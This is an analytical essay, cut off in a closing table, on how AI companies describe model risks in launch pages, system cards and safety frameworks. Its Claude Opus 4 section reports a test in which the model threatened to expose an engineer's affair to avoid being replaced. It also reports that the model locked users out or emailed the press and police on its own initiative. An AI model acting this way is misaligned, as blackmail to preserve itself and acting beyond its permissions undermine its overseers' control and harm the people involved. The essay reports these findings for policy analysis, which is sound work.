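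Nieborg and colleagues object that nobody can know every choice open to humanity, so nobody can know that AGI is inevitable. That is true, but OpenAI's argument would work almost as well if AGI were merely very likely. The argument is weaker in assuming that the race would continue whatever OpenAI did. According to Nieborg and colleagues, the launch of ChatGPT set off a frenzy in which universities, charities and governments abandoned their existing plans and concentrated on AI. OpenAI's products helped to attract its growing number of competitors, so it can hardly treat that growth as outside its influence. The central question is how much one company's restraint would slow the others, and neither OpenAI's post nor its critics' paper estimates this.

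### Future catastrophes and present harms

A related criticism is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, applies this criticism to Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, two television and conference interviews from the same year, and the safety pages of OpenAI's website as of June 2024.

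She found that OpenAI repeatedly paired promises of enormous benefits with warnings of enormous dangers. On one page it wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems, but could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". She argues that this pairing makes development look necessary and OpenAI look responsible, while bias, disinformation and exploitative work get only brief mentions. Policymakers may then write rules for hypothetical systems and neglect the ones in use.

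Molina Avila's material was bound to contain a lot of talk about risk, because she found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks" and analysed only the parts of the hearing that fitted her theme. The material also includes a counterexample, in which Altman named a harm from a model already on sale. He said that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs", then immediately predicted better new ones, which Molina Avila reads as minimising the harm.

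She says that caring about present harms is compatible with caring about future ones. She therefore needs evidence that concern about future harms displaces concern about present ones, such as lawmakers who ask fewer questions about bias after hearing about extinction. She doesn't provide any, and mostly writes that OpenAI's language "may" or "could" have this effect. The word counts can't show displacement either, since articles about extinction and faulty medical advice both add to the total for "risk".

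### What would reveal a company's priorities

OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement in its non-profit tax return for 2024, the year in which it used "safe" most often. The return, *Form 990* (2025), gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reports that every earlier return had included "safely", and that the change has raised concerns about OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety. The scholar of non-profit accountability who spotted the deletion notes, in a piece for The Fletcher School at Tufts University, that it coincided with OpenAI's turn from a non-profit into a business, and that the company faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products.

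Word counts from OpenAI's website suggest that the company cared more about safety in 2024 than ever, but its tax return, which dropped "safely" from the mission, suggests the opposite. Neither shows what OpenAI did. The deletion may also be a smaller change than it looks, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already stated the mission without "safely", and the company may simply have brought its tax return into line with the charter.

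A better test would begin by measuring the words properly. Researchers would calculate rates per thousand words and label each use of "safety" or "risk" by the harm it refers to, whether that is a biological weapon, a biased hiring tool or a suicidal user. They would include articles about bias, privacy or working conditions that never mention "ethics". They would then collect evidence of conduct on the same harms:

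- how many staff and how much computing power the company devotes to each
- which tests it runs before release, and whether it publishes the results
- whether a bad result has ever delayed or changed a launch
- how quickly it acts when users report harm

Researchers could use several years of data on several companies to check whether a company that starts talking more about a harm goes on to do more about it. If it doesn't, its statements are a poor guide to its priorities. Much of the evidence on staff and computing power is internal to the companies, but outsiders can already see published tests, release dates and the capabilities that each company's safety framework tracks.

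*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checks companies' promises to the US government against public evidence. It credits Anthropic with reporting safety evaluations because the company published results on cybersecurity and on whether a model could copy itself and operate independently. It gives Anthropic no credit for empowering its trust and safety teams. Anthropic had said that speeding up safety work was a key goal, but the researchers found no evidence about those teams.

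Scoring of this kind still requires judgement. Anthropic had invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers gave it no credit towards its promise of public education, reasoning that the exercise did not improve citizens' understanding of AI. A company can also receive a failing mark either because it did nothing or because it never published what it did.

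## Launch pages and system cards: one model described twice

Companies often publish a model's launch page and its system card on the same day, so readers can compare the two descriptions right away. Some differences are normal, because buyers and safety researchers need different facts. A difference becomes a problem when someone who read only the launch page would miss a risk the company knew about.

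### GPT-5: expert-level intelligence for everyone

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, promising "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). Altman told journalists that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025).

According to the launch page, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases on OpenAI's internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, when it used its slower reasoning mode. That is impressive, but the experts did better in the other half, and a user who isn't an expert will struggle to tell whether a given answer is as good as an expert's.

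Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, quote some of the uses OpenAI suggested, including poetry, "understanding cancer risk" and planning a band's world tour. Listing these uses together doesn't show that questions about cancer risk need far more care than poetry. A bad poem wastes a few minutes, but a wrong answer about cancer risk might persuade someone to skip a scan.

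OpenAI called GPT-5 its best model yet for health questions and reported a score of 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, which grades answers against criteria that doctors defined. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the reasoning model earned this score, while the faster model, which OpenAI says answers most questions, scored 25.5%. GPT-5 automatically sends harder questions to the reasoning model, so that model may well handle a serious medical question, but the 46.2% score doesn't apply to the whole product.

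OpenAI warned on the launch page that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional" and suggested using it to understand results and prepare questions for a doctor. It added in the system card that the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". Someone who wants to know whether a lump is dangerous needs that warning more than a safety researcher does.

The two documents also present factual errors differently. On the launch page, OpenAI wrote that the reasoning model's answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of an earlier model, o3. The system card includes results on short factual questions that the models had to answer without searching the web. The reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong, and declined to answer only about 5%. A smaller version got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about half. The difference in how often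 they declined matters because people value experts partly for admitting when they don't know. Everyday error rates should be lower than on this test, since ChatGPT can normally search the web.

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. A model that scores better gives fewer wrong answers, but people may also be less likely to check its answers. HealthBench grades only the answers, so to measure over-reliance, OpenAI would have to study what people do after reading them, such as whether they put off seeing a doctor.

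The sales description could also encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI wrote that using GPT-5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", and offered optional personalities, including one called Listener. The launch page covers excessive flattery, which OpenAI had reduced, but not dependence. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on tests for emotional dependence, which was hard to measure partly because it seemed to be rare. Microsoft's testers found that the model could do better at recognising and responding to some users in distress.

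OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives results from such tests. OpenAI had gone back and tested the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model, which followed OpenAI's rules in 51% of the test cases on emotional reliance and 27% of those on delusions, psychosis and mania. An updated model, released on 3 October after work with more than 170 mental health experts, scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI built the tests from situations its models handled badly, so the August figures greatly overstate how often the model failed in ordinary use. At launch, OpenAI already had tests for conversations about self-harm, but it had no finished test for this weakness, and people used a model described as a "helpful friend" for about eight weeks before OpenAI fixed it.

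### Do human-like words make people trust a machine more?

"Friend", "expert" and "thinking" are anthropomorphic language, wording that attributes human traits to a machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent text leads people to perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds, and that knowing it comes from a computer may not stop them. They suggest that grammar may add to the effect, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb presents a program as a speaker.

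Experimental results are more mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 954 people, randomly assigning each to read descriptions of fictitious AI products with or without human-like wording. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and type of human-like wording than on whether the wording was human-like at all.

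In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied how the system itself spoke. They had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated chatbot that answered in text, with or without a voice, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants who heard the voice found the chatbot more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Using "I" raised the accuracy ratings and lowered the perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested.

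In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

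These studies don't support a general rule that human-like wording increases trust. They also involved fictional or simulated systems and brief use, so they can't show what happens when a famous company calls its product a friend and people talk to it daily for months. I suspect the product's voice and behaviour affect users more than the launch page, which most of them will never read. The launch page may matter more to the journalists and managers who decide what to tell others about the model.

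### Claude Opus 4: a coding model with an inbox

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as "the world's best coding model". It cited the model's score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and its ability to work on a task for hours. A manager who reads this will probably worry about faulty code.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 also describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company and had access to emails. The emails implied that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

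Anthropic built this scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as sending pleas to people in charge. The 84% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail a customer. Anthropic concluded that the concerning behaviour in its tests did not amount to a major new risk, although it released the model under stricter protections than its predecessors.

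Another finding in the card is closer to normal use. When Opus 4 had command-line access and was told to take initiative, it sometimes responded to serious wrongdoing by users by locking them out of systems or emailing the press and the police. A coding assistant needs a command line, and a company that wants hours of unsupervised work might easily tell it to take initiative. The access and instructions that made this behaviour possible are therefore much the same as those that make Opus 4 useful as a programmer.

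The obvious safeguard is to limit what the model can access. A coding assistant rarely needs to email strangers, for example. But a buyer who has just read about benchmark scores is unlikely to think of this, because the label "coding model" describes the model's work without mentioning its access. The word "blackmail" fairly describes the messages, but it suggests a settled motive that the test could not establish, and it draws attention away from the permissions a customer can control.

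### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on one test

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was putting more about risk on its launch pages. On Astra's page, OpenAI gives the model's cybersecurity rating and acknowledges that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The argument after the launch was mostly about Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it had almost reached the maximum score.

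ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published its own results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember and use.

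| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models write private reasoning before each action. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. When the record of a game grew too long, the harness also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI's settings keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. Astra's best score with these settings cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run on the standard harness.

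Both scores are correct, since Astra achieved each under the stated conditions. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. OpenAI uses its own settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so its score is closer to what customers get.

The 99.9% score is the better guide to what somebody could do with Astra, because a hostile user would choose the settings that work best. An assessor who relied on the 62.7% score would underestimate how well the model learns in an unfamiliar environment. Both scores measure skill at puzzle games, which is only indirect evidence of skill at anything dangerous.

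The standard harness is more useful for measuring how fast models are improving. Astra scored 62.7% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was 99.9% with 7.8%, and admits that TNW published it too. OpenAI's launch page puts 99.9% and 7.8% in the same row. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with different settings, but doesn't explain that Sol's score came from the standard harness.

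OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered because it had tested Sol with both sets. On the public games, its new settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they had the same proportional effect on the official test's games, Sol would have scored about 22% there. Astra's score would still be four or five times as high, rather than thirteen times.

Letting Sol retain its own reasoning nearly tripled its score without any change to the model. A company that repeats its risk assessment only when it trains a new model would miss an improvement like that.

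There is a separate dispute about whether OpenAI's settings were fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW points out that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be right, because any customer can turn the features on for OpenAI's models, but a rival can't use them for its own. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, had already set a standard in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to all customers, provided testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's settings seem to meet that standard.

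Other numbers on the launch page are harder to defend, because outsiders can't check them. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found five changed figures. Astra's rate on an internal test of false claims went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers looked for the method in Astra's system card and found that it did not give the number of test items. If the test had 200 items (an invented figure), a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, so the difference between 4.2% and 2% could easily be chance.

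### Is Astra AGI?

Axios reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Brockman shared Huang's declaration and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

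The people arguing about Astra use different definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as largely autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A score on puzzle games is weak evidence of AGI under the first definition and covers only a small part of the second. ARC Prize said before Astra existed that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still holds that view because its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office workflows, is more relevant to OpenAI's definition, but knowing whether Astra outperforms people would require human scores on the same tasks.

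Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in his own definition of AGI. The main problem with the claim for risk assessment is that "AGI" specifies no task, tool or user, so nobody can base a threat model on it. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for Astra caused less excitement but specifies all three much better.

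### The case against debunking

Comparing 62.7% with 99.9% is a kind of debunking, and Zhang and colleagues argue that debunking misses much of what capability claims do. They studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta arrange these claims on their websites. They focused on models from 2024 and 2025 and deliberately set aside whether the claims are true.

AI companies publish long lists of uses for their models. One OpenAI page includes prompts for finding a yoga mat that won't slip and for explaining nostalgia to a small child. Meta lists English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese as six capabilities of its Llama 3 model. Success means something different for each item, but listing them together makes them look like the same kind of thing.

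Zhang and colleagues trace this to the way employers and consultants have talked about workers for decades. A CV may list "listening", "Photoshop" and "French" as skills, as if a person carried all three from job to job. Once people think of listening as a skill, they can imagine measuring, ranking and paying for it. AI companies then offer the same skills as product features, so people can rent skills they once had to learn. Benchmark tables add to the effect by listing separate percentages for health, mathematics and coding.

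On this view, the harm doesn't depend on exaggeration. Caring for someone involves people who depend on each other. If a company describes care as a capability, people discuss how good the model is at it and stop asking whether they want care to work that way. A critic who replies that the model scores only 60% is still answering the company's question. Zhang and colleagues grant that debunking is useful "ground-clearing", but want critics to challenge the assumptions that make such claims plausible and to support workers who organise for better conditions.

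GPT-5 fits part of this argument well. OpenAI presented empathy as a quality of the model's answers, and testers can grade answers one by one. Dependence develops between a person and a product over many conversations, so someone who thinks of empathy as a feature can easily miss it. That may be one reason OpenAI had better tests for health answers than for emotional reliance when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI's own explanation, that emotional reliance is rare and hard to measure, is also plausible.

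But Zhang and colleagues examined only the companies' texts. They don't show that readers of these pages come to see care or teaching as interchangeable skills, or that managers cut jobs because of the wording rather than the savings they expect.

Accuracy also matters more than they allow, because it determines which safeguards people need. OpenAI improved GPT-5's behaviour towards distressed users after it built tests that showed how badly the August version did on hard cases. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about cancer, its users need clearer warnings and quicker referrals to a doctor. If its answers are right but lonely people talk to nobody else, better answers won't help them and may make the problem worse. A regulator has to find out which problem exists before choosing a remedy, and that requires testing both what the model does and how people use it.

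## Which harms company safety frameworks count

OpenAI launched GPT-5 without a finished test for emotional reliance. This didn't violate its safety framework, because the framework doesn't cover that harm. A company can study a harm, write policies about it and try to reduce it without putting it in the framework. But only harms in the framework have thresholds, and without a threshold the company hasn't committed to hold a model back until it has better safeguards.

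OpenAI's current list of harms is in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company was still using the framework's ratings in November 2026, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model rated "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Five criteria for a dangerous capability

OpenAI puts a capability in a "Tracked Category", which it tests before each major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

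- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can find or build tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** without the most advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools such as those available in 2021.
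- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

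The table applies the criteria to a harm that OpenAI tracks and one that it doesn't. OpenAI has not published an assessment of the second harm, so the right-hand column is only one reading of its wording.

| Criterion | A novice makes and releases a known pathogen | Users become dependent on a chatbot, and some suffer grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: the model helps with laboratory problems | Yes: the model responds badly to distressed users over many conversations |
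| Measurable | Partly: OpenAI tests knowledge of five stages, from idea to release | Partly: OpenAI had tests by October 2025 |
| Severe | Yes, if the disease spreads | Only if harm to many separate people counts as one harm |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall an epidemic | No: OpenAI can change the model while the harm is building up |

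Emotional dependence could meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which has no time limit and doesn't require a single event. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to grave harm for one in 100,000 of them each year (both figures are invented), that would be 5,000 people. The harm is more likely to fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because it happens to one person at a time and the company can correct the model along the way.

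This criterion is reasonable because a company can learn from slow harms after release but may get no second chance with an epidemic. However, this reasoning holds only if somebody is watching for slow harms and will act on them, and OpenAI does not commit to doing either in the framework.

Severity alone doesn't always qualify a harm for routine testing. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its "Research Categories", which it studies but does not routinely test for. It explained that the risk can't be fully studied outside government because much of the relevant expertise is classified, and that anyone building a weapon would also face large physical barriers. The Research Categories also include models acting autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards.

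OpenAI applied its criteria more flexibly to AI self-improvement. Faster AI research doesn't injure anyone by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because it could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" and is "potentially irremediable". Several other harms would also qualify if OpenAI applied its criteria as flexibly to them.

### From "allow" to "demand"

Coggins and colleagues used a scale from the study of affordances to try to measure how firmly the framework commits OpenAI to anything. On this scale, to "allow" an action is neutral, to "encourage" it is to make it easier or more attractive, and to "request" it is to ask for it while leaving a way out. To "demand" an action is to require it with no way out, and to "refuse" it is to block it so that nobody can get around the block.

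The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. One comparison of these with OpenAI's tracked and research categories concluded that OpenAI did not prioritise 21 of the 24 for evaluation.

| What OpenAI does about the risk, on their reading | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities; failures of governance |
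| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; competition between developers |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Discrimination; privacy; disinformation; fraud; over-reliance; inequality; environmental harm |

Even the three categories with some evaluation have gaps. For example, OpenAI doesn't ask for tests of whether a model can help develop autonomous weapons or high explosives.

The figure of 21 makes the framework look narrower than it is, because every category counts equally, however much harm it could cause. The list also includes the welfare of AI systems, and a policy on catastrophes should leave out most of the list. Some of the table's classifications are also debatable. The table lists OpenAI as merely "allowing" evaluation of security weaknesses in AI systems, although the company's framework has two pages of security controls, including test attacks on its own systems.

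OpenAI also deals with many of the remaining harms elsewhere. It says in the framework that its wider safety work covers less severe risks, and Coggins and colleagues list some of the tests it ran on two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, fairness, factual errors, disallowed content and deception. But the framework gives no guidelines for safeguards against harms outside OpenAI's priorities, as Coggins and colleagues point out, so a bad score for bias doesn't stop a release the way a High rating for biology does.

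Their finding that OpenAI "demands" no evaluation at all follows largely from their method. They reason that a PDF can't force a chief executive to do anything, but by that reasoning no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however strict its wording. They are also inconsistent, because they classify a sentence in the same PDF, which denies OpenAI's safety advisers a veto, as a "refuse", the strongest kind of block. That sentence does differ in practice from what the PDF says about evaluation, because the chief executive has the power to enforce the denial of a veto and to ignore the rest.

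Coggins and colleagues also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. Version 2 drops the "low" and "medium" ratings because, according to OpenAI, they had played no part in its decisions. "Encourages" is too strong, since the earlier policy already allowed the company to release medium-rated models. But the change did deprive outsiders of a public sign that a model was getting closer to High, which a rise from low to medium had given them.

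In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risks from models misbehaving inside the company. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

### Who can overrule the safety advisers

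Coggins and colleagues' strongest finding is that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releasing a model and also chooses the people who advise it. Those advisers, the Safety Advisory Group, are company leaders who review the test results and recommend whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and sets the budget for the safety work. It can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

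The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues doubt that this is an effective check, partly because they believe Altman, the chief executive, still co-leads the committee, as he did when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. This criticism was out of date, because OpenAI said that September that it was making the committee independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman. They have better evidence that the board's formal power may have little effect in practice: it tried to hold Altman to account in 2023 by dismissing him, but he returned within days.

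Someone has to make the final decision on a launch, and at most companies it is the chief executive. It matters more whether anyone outside the company would learn that the chief executive had rejected the advisers' recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model and lets employees request a summary of the advisers' recommendation, with some exceptions, but it does not specifically promise to tell the public about a disagreement.

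Who controls the budget also matters. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Its framework commits the company to tests and reviews but not to a minimum number of staff, so the public can't use the framework to settle the dispute.

### How persuasion left the list

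OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its framework, published as a beta that December. It removed the category in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving persuasion risks out of its framework. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It already banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigated influence operations. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also forbade manipulating people's political views. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they failed to meet.

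Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on his blog thezvi, that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion could explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. But OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, so it may instead have judged that persuasion's harms weren't severe enough. If so, evidence of larger effects should lead OpenAI to restore the category, whereas even a very high test score wouldn't if the reason was that the harms are slow and reversible.

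According to the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI "no longer sees" mass manipulation as "a critical risk". A reader could take this to mean that OpenAI had once rated the risk Critical, but its models had only reached Medium. The experts quoted in the article disagreed about OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion might be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the decision reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

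Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description, but the timing doesn't prove a motive, because in the same revision OpenAI also introduced explicit criteria and kept tracking biology, where its models had also reached medium.

Newer evidence weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. So researchers can measure persuasion and compare it with human skill, at least in experiments.

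This doesn't show that persuasion meets the other criteria. A donation to charity is usually good, and Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. To establish severe harm, someone would have to show how a persuasive model leads to a stolen election or mass violence, and how much it adds to what propagandists can already do. A stolen election might well count as irremediable, though, since nobody can easily rerun it years later.

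### What European rules changed

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code specifies four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, uses the same four in a template for company frameworks. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

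In May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how it meets its legal obligations in Europe and California (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that the separate *Preparedness Framework* remained "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework lists all four of the EU's risks and sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. That threshold covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

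OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", although it had tracked persuasion under its own framework from December 2023 to April 2025. It also argues that monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing before release.

OpenAI has a point, because the damage from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whom they reach, which a test of the model can't measure. But monitoring starts only once people have the model. Testing is useful alongside it, because a poor or alarming result would help the company decide how closely to watch and whom to exclude.

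The missing tiers also affect enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law. Because that framework has no tier for manipulation, a regulator would struggle to name a test result that should have stopped a release.

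OpenAI's main written rule on manipulation is still the Model Spec. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A behaviour rule forbids a model from manipulating people, but the company would need a threshold to specify its response if the model does so anyway.

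### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

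OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world no matter what OpenAI did, and would make OpenAI's own safeguards less effective. If anyone could get the same help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a strict filter on ChatGPT would block legitimate work and prevent few attacks. But if the rival's model were less capable or harder to use, the filter would still prevent some harm.

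Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". He and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, warned of a race to the bottom. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the other developer on safety limits such a race, but it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to a less careful company. The promise not to add meaningful risk has the same weakness as comparing each version of GPT-2 only with the previous one, which is that small increases add up. If five companies in turn each raise the risk by 3% and consider that too small to matter, the total risk rises by about 16%.

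Competitors' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI promises public acknowledgement only for formal adjustments, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a recommendation without the public knowing. But when OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track, it compares the model with tools from around 2021, so competitors' newer models don't change the baseline.

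Anthropic went further in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. This version, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, it built the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's headline, Anthropic dropped the pledge to avoid slower development.

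The best argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may do little except put less careful ones in the lead. Like OpenAI's case for building superintelligence, this argument depends largely on whether rivals would slow down too. The drawback is that the new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge to pause when competition is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest and the pledge matters most. A company with a long lead can stop for a few months without losing much ground. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

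A company can still pause without a firm pledge to do so. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These actions are costly and are better evidence of its priorities than the wording of a policy. But a company that pauses by choice also decides when to resume, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it resumed too early.

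### Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's framework is vague in places, but most others are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five of the results, with the median for all twelve, were:

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
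|---|---|---|---|---|---|
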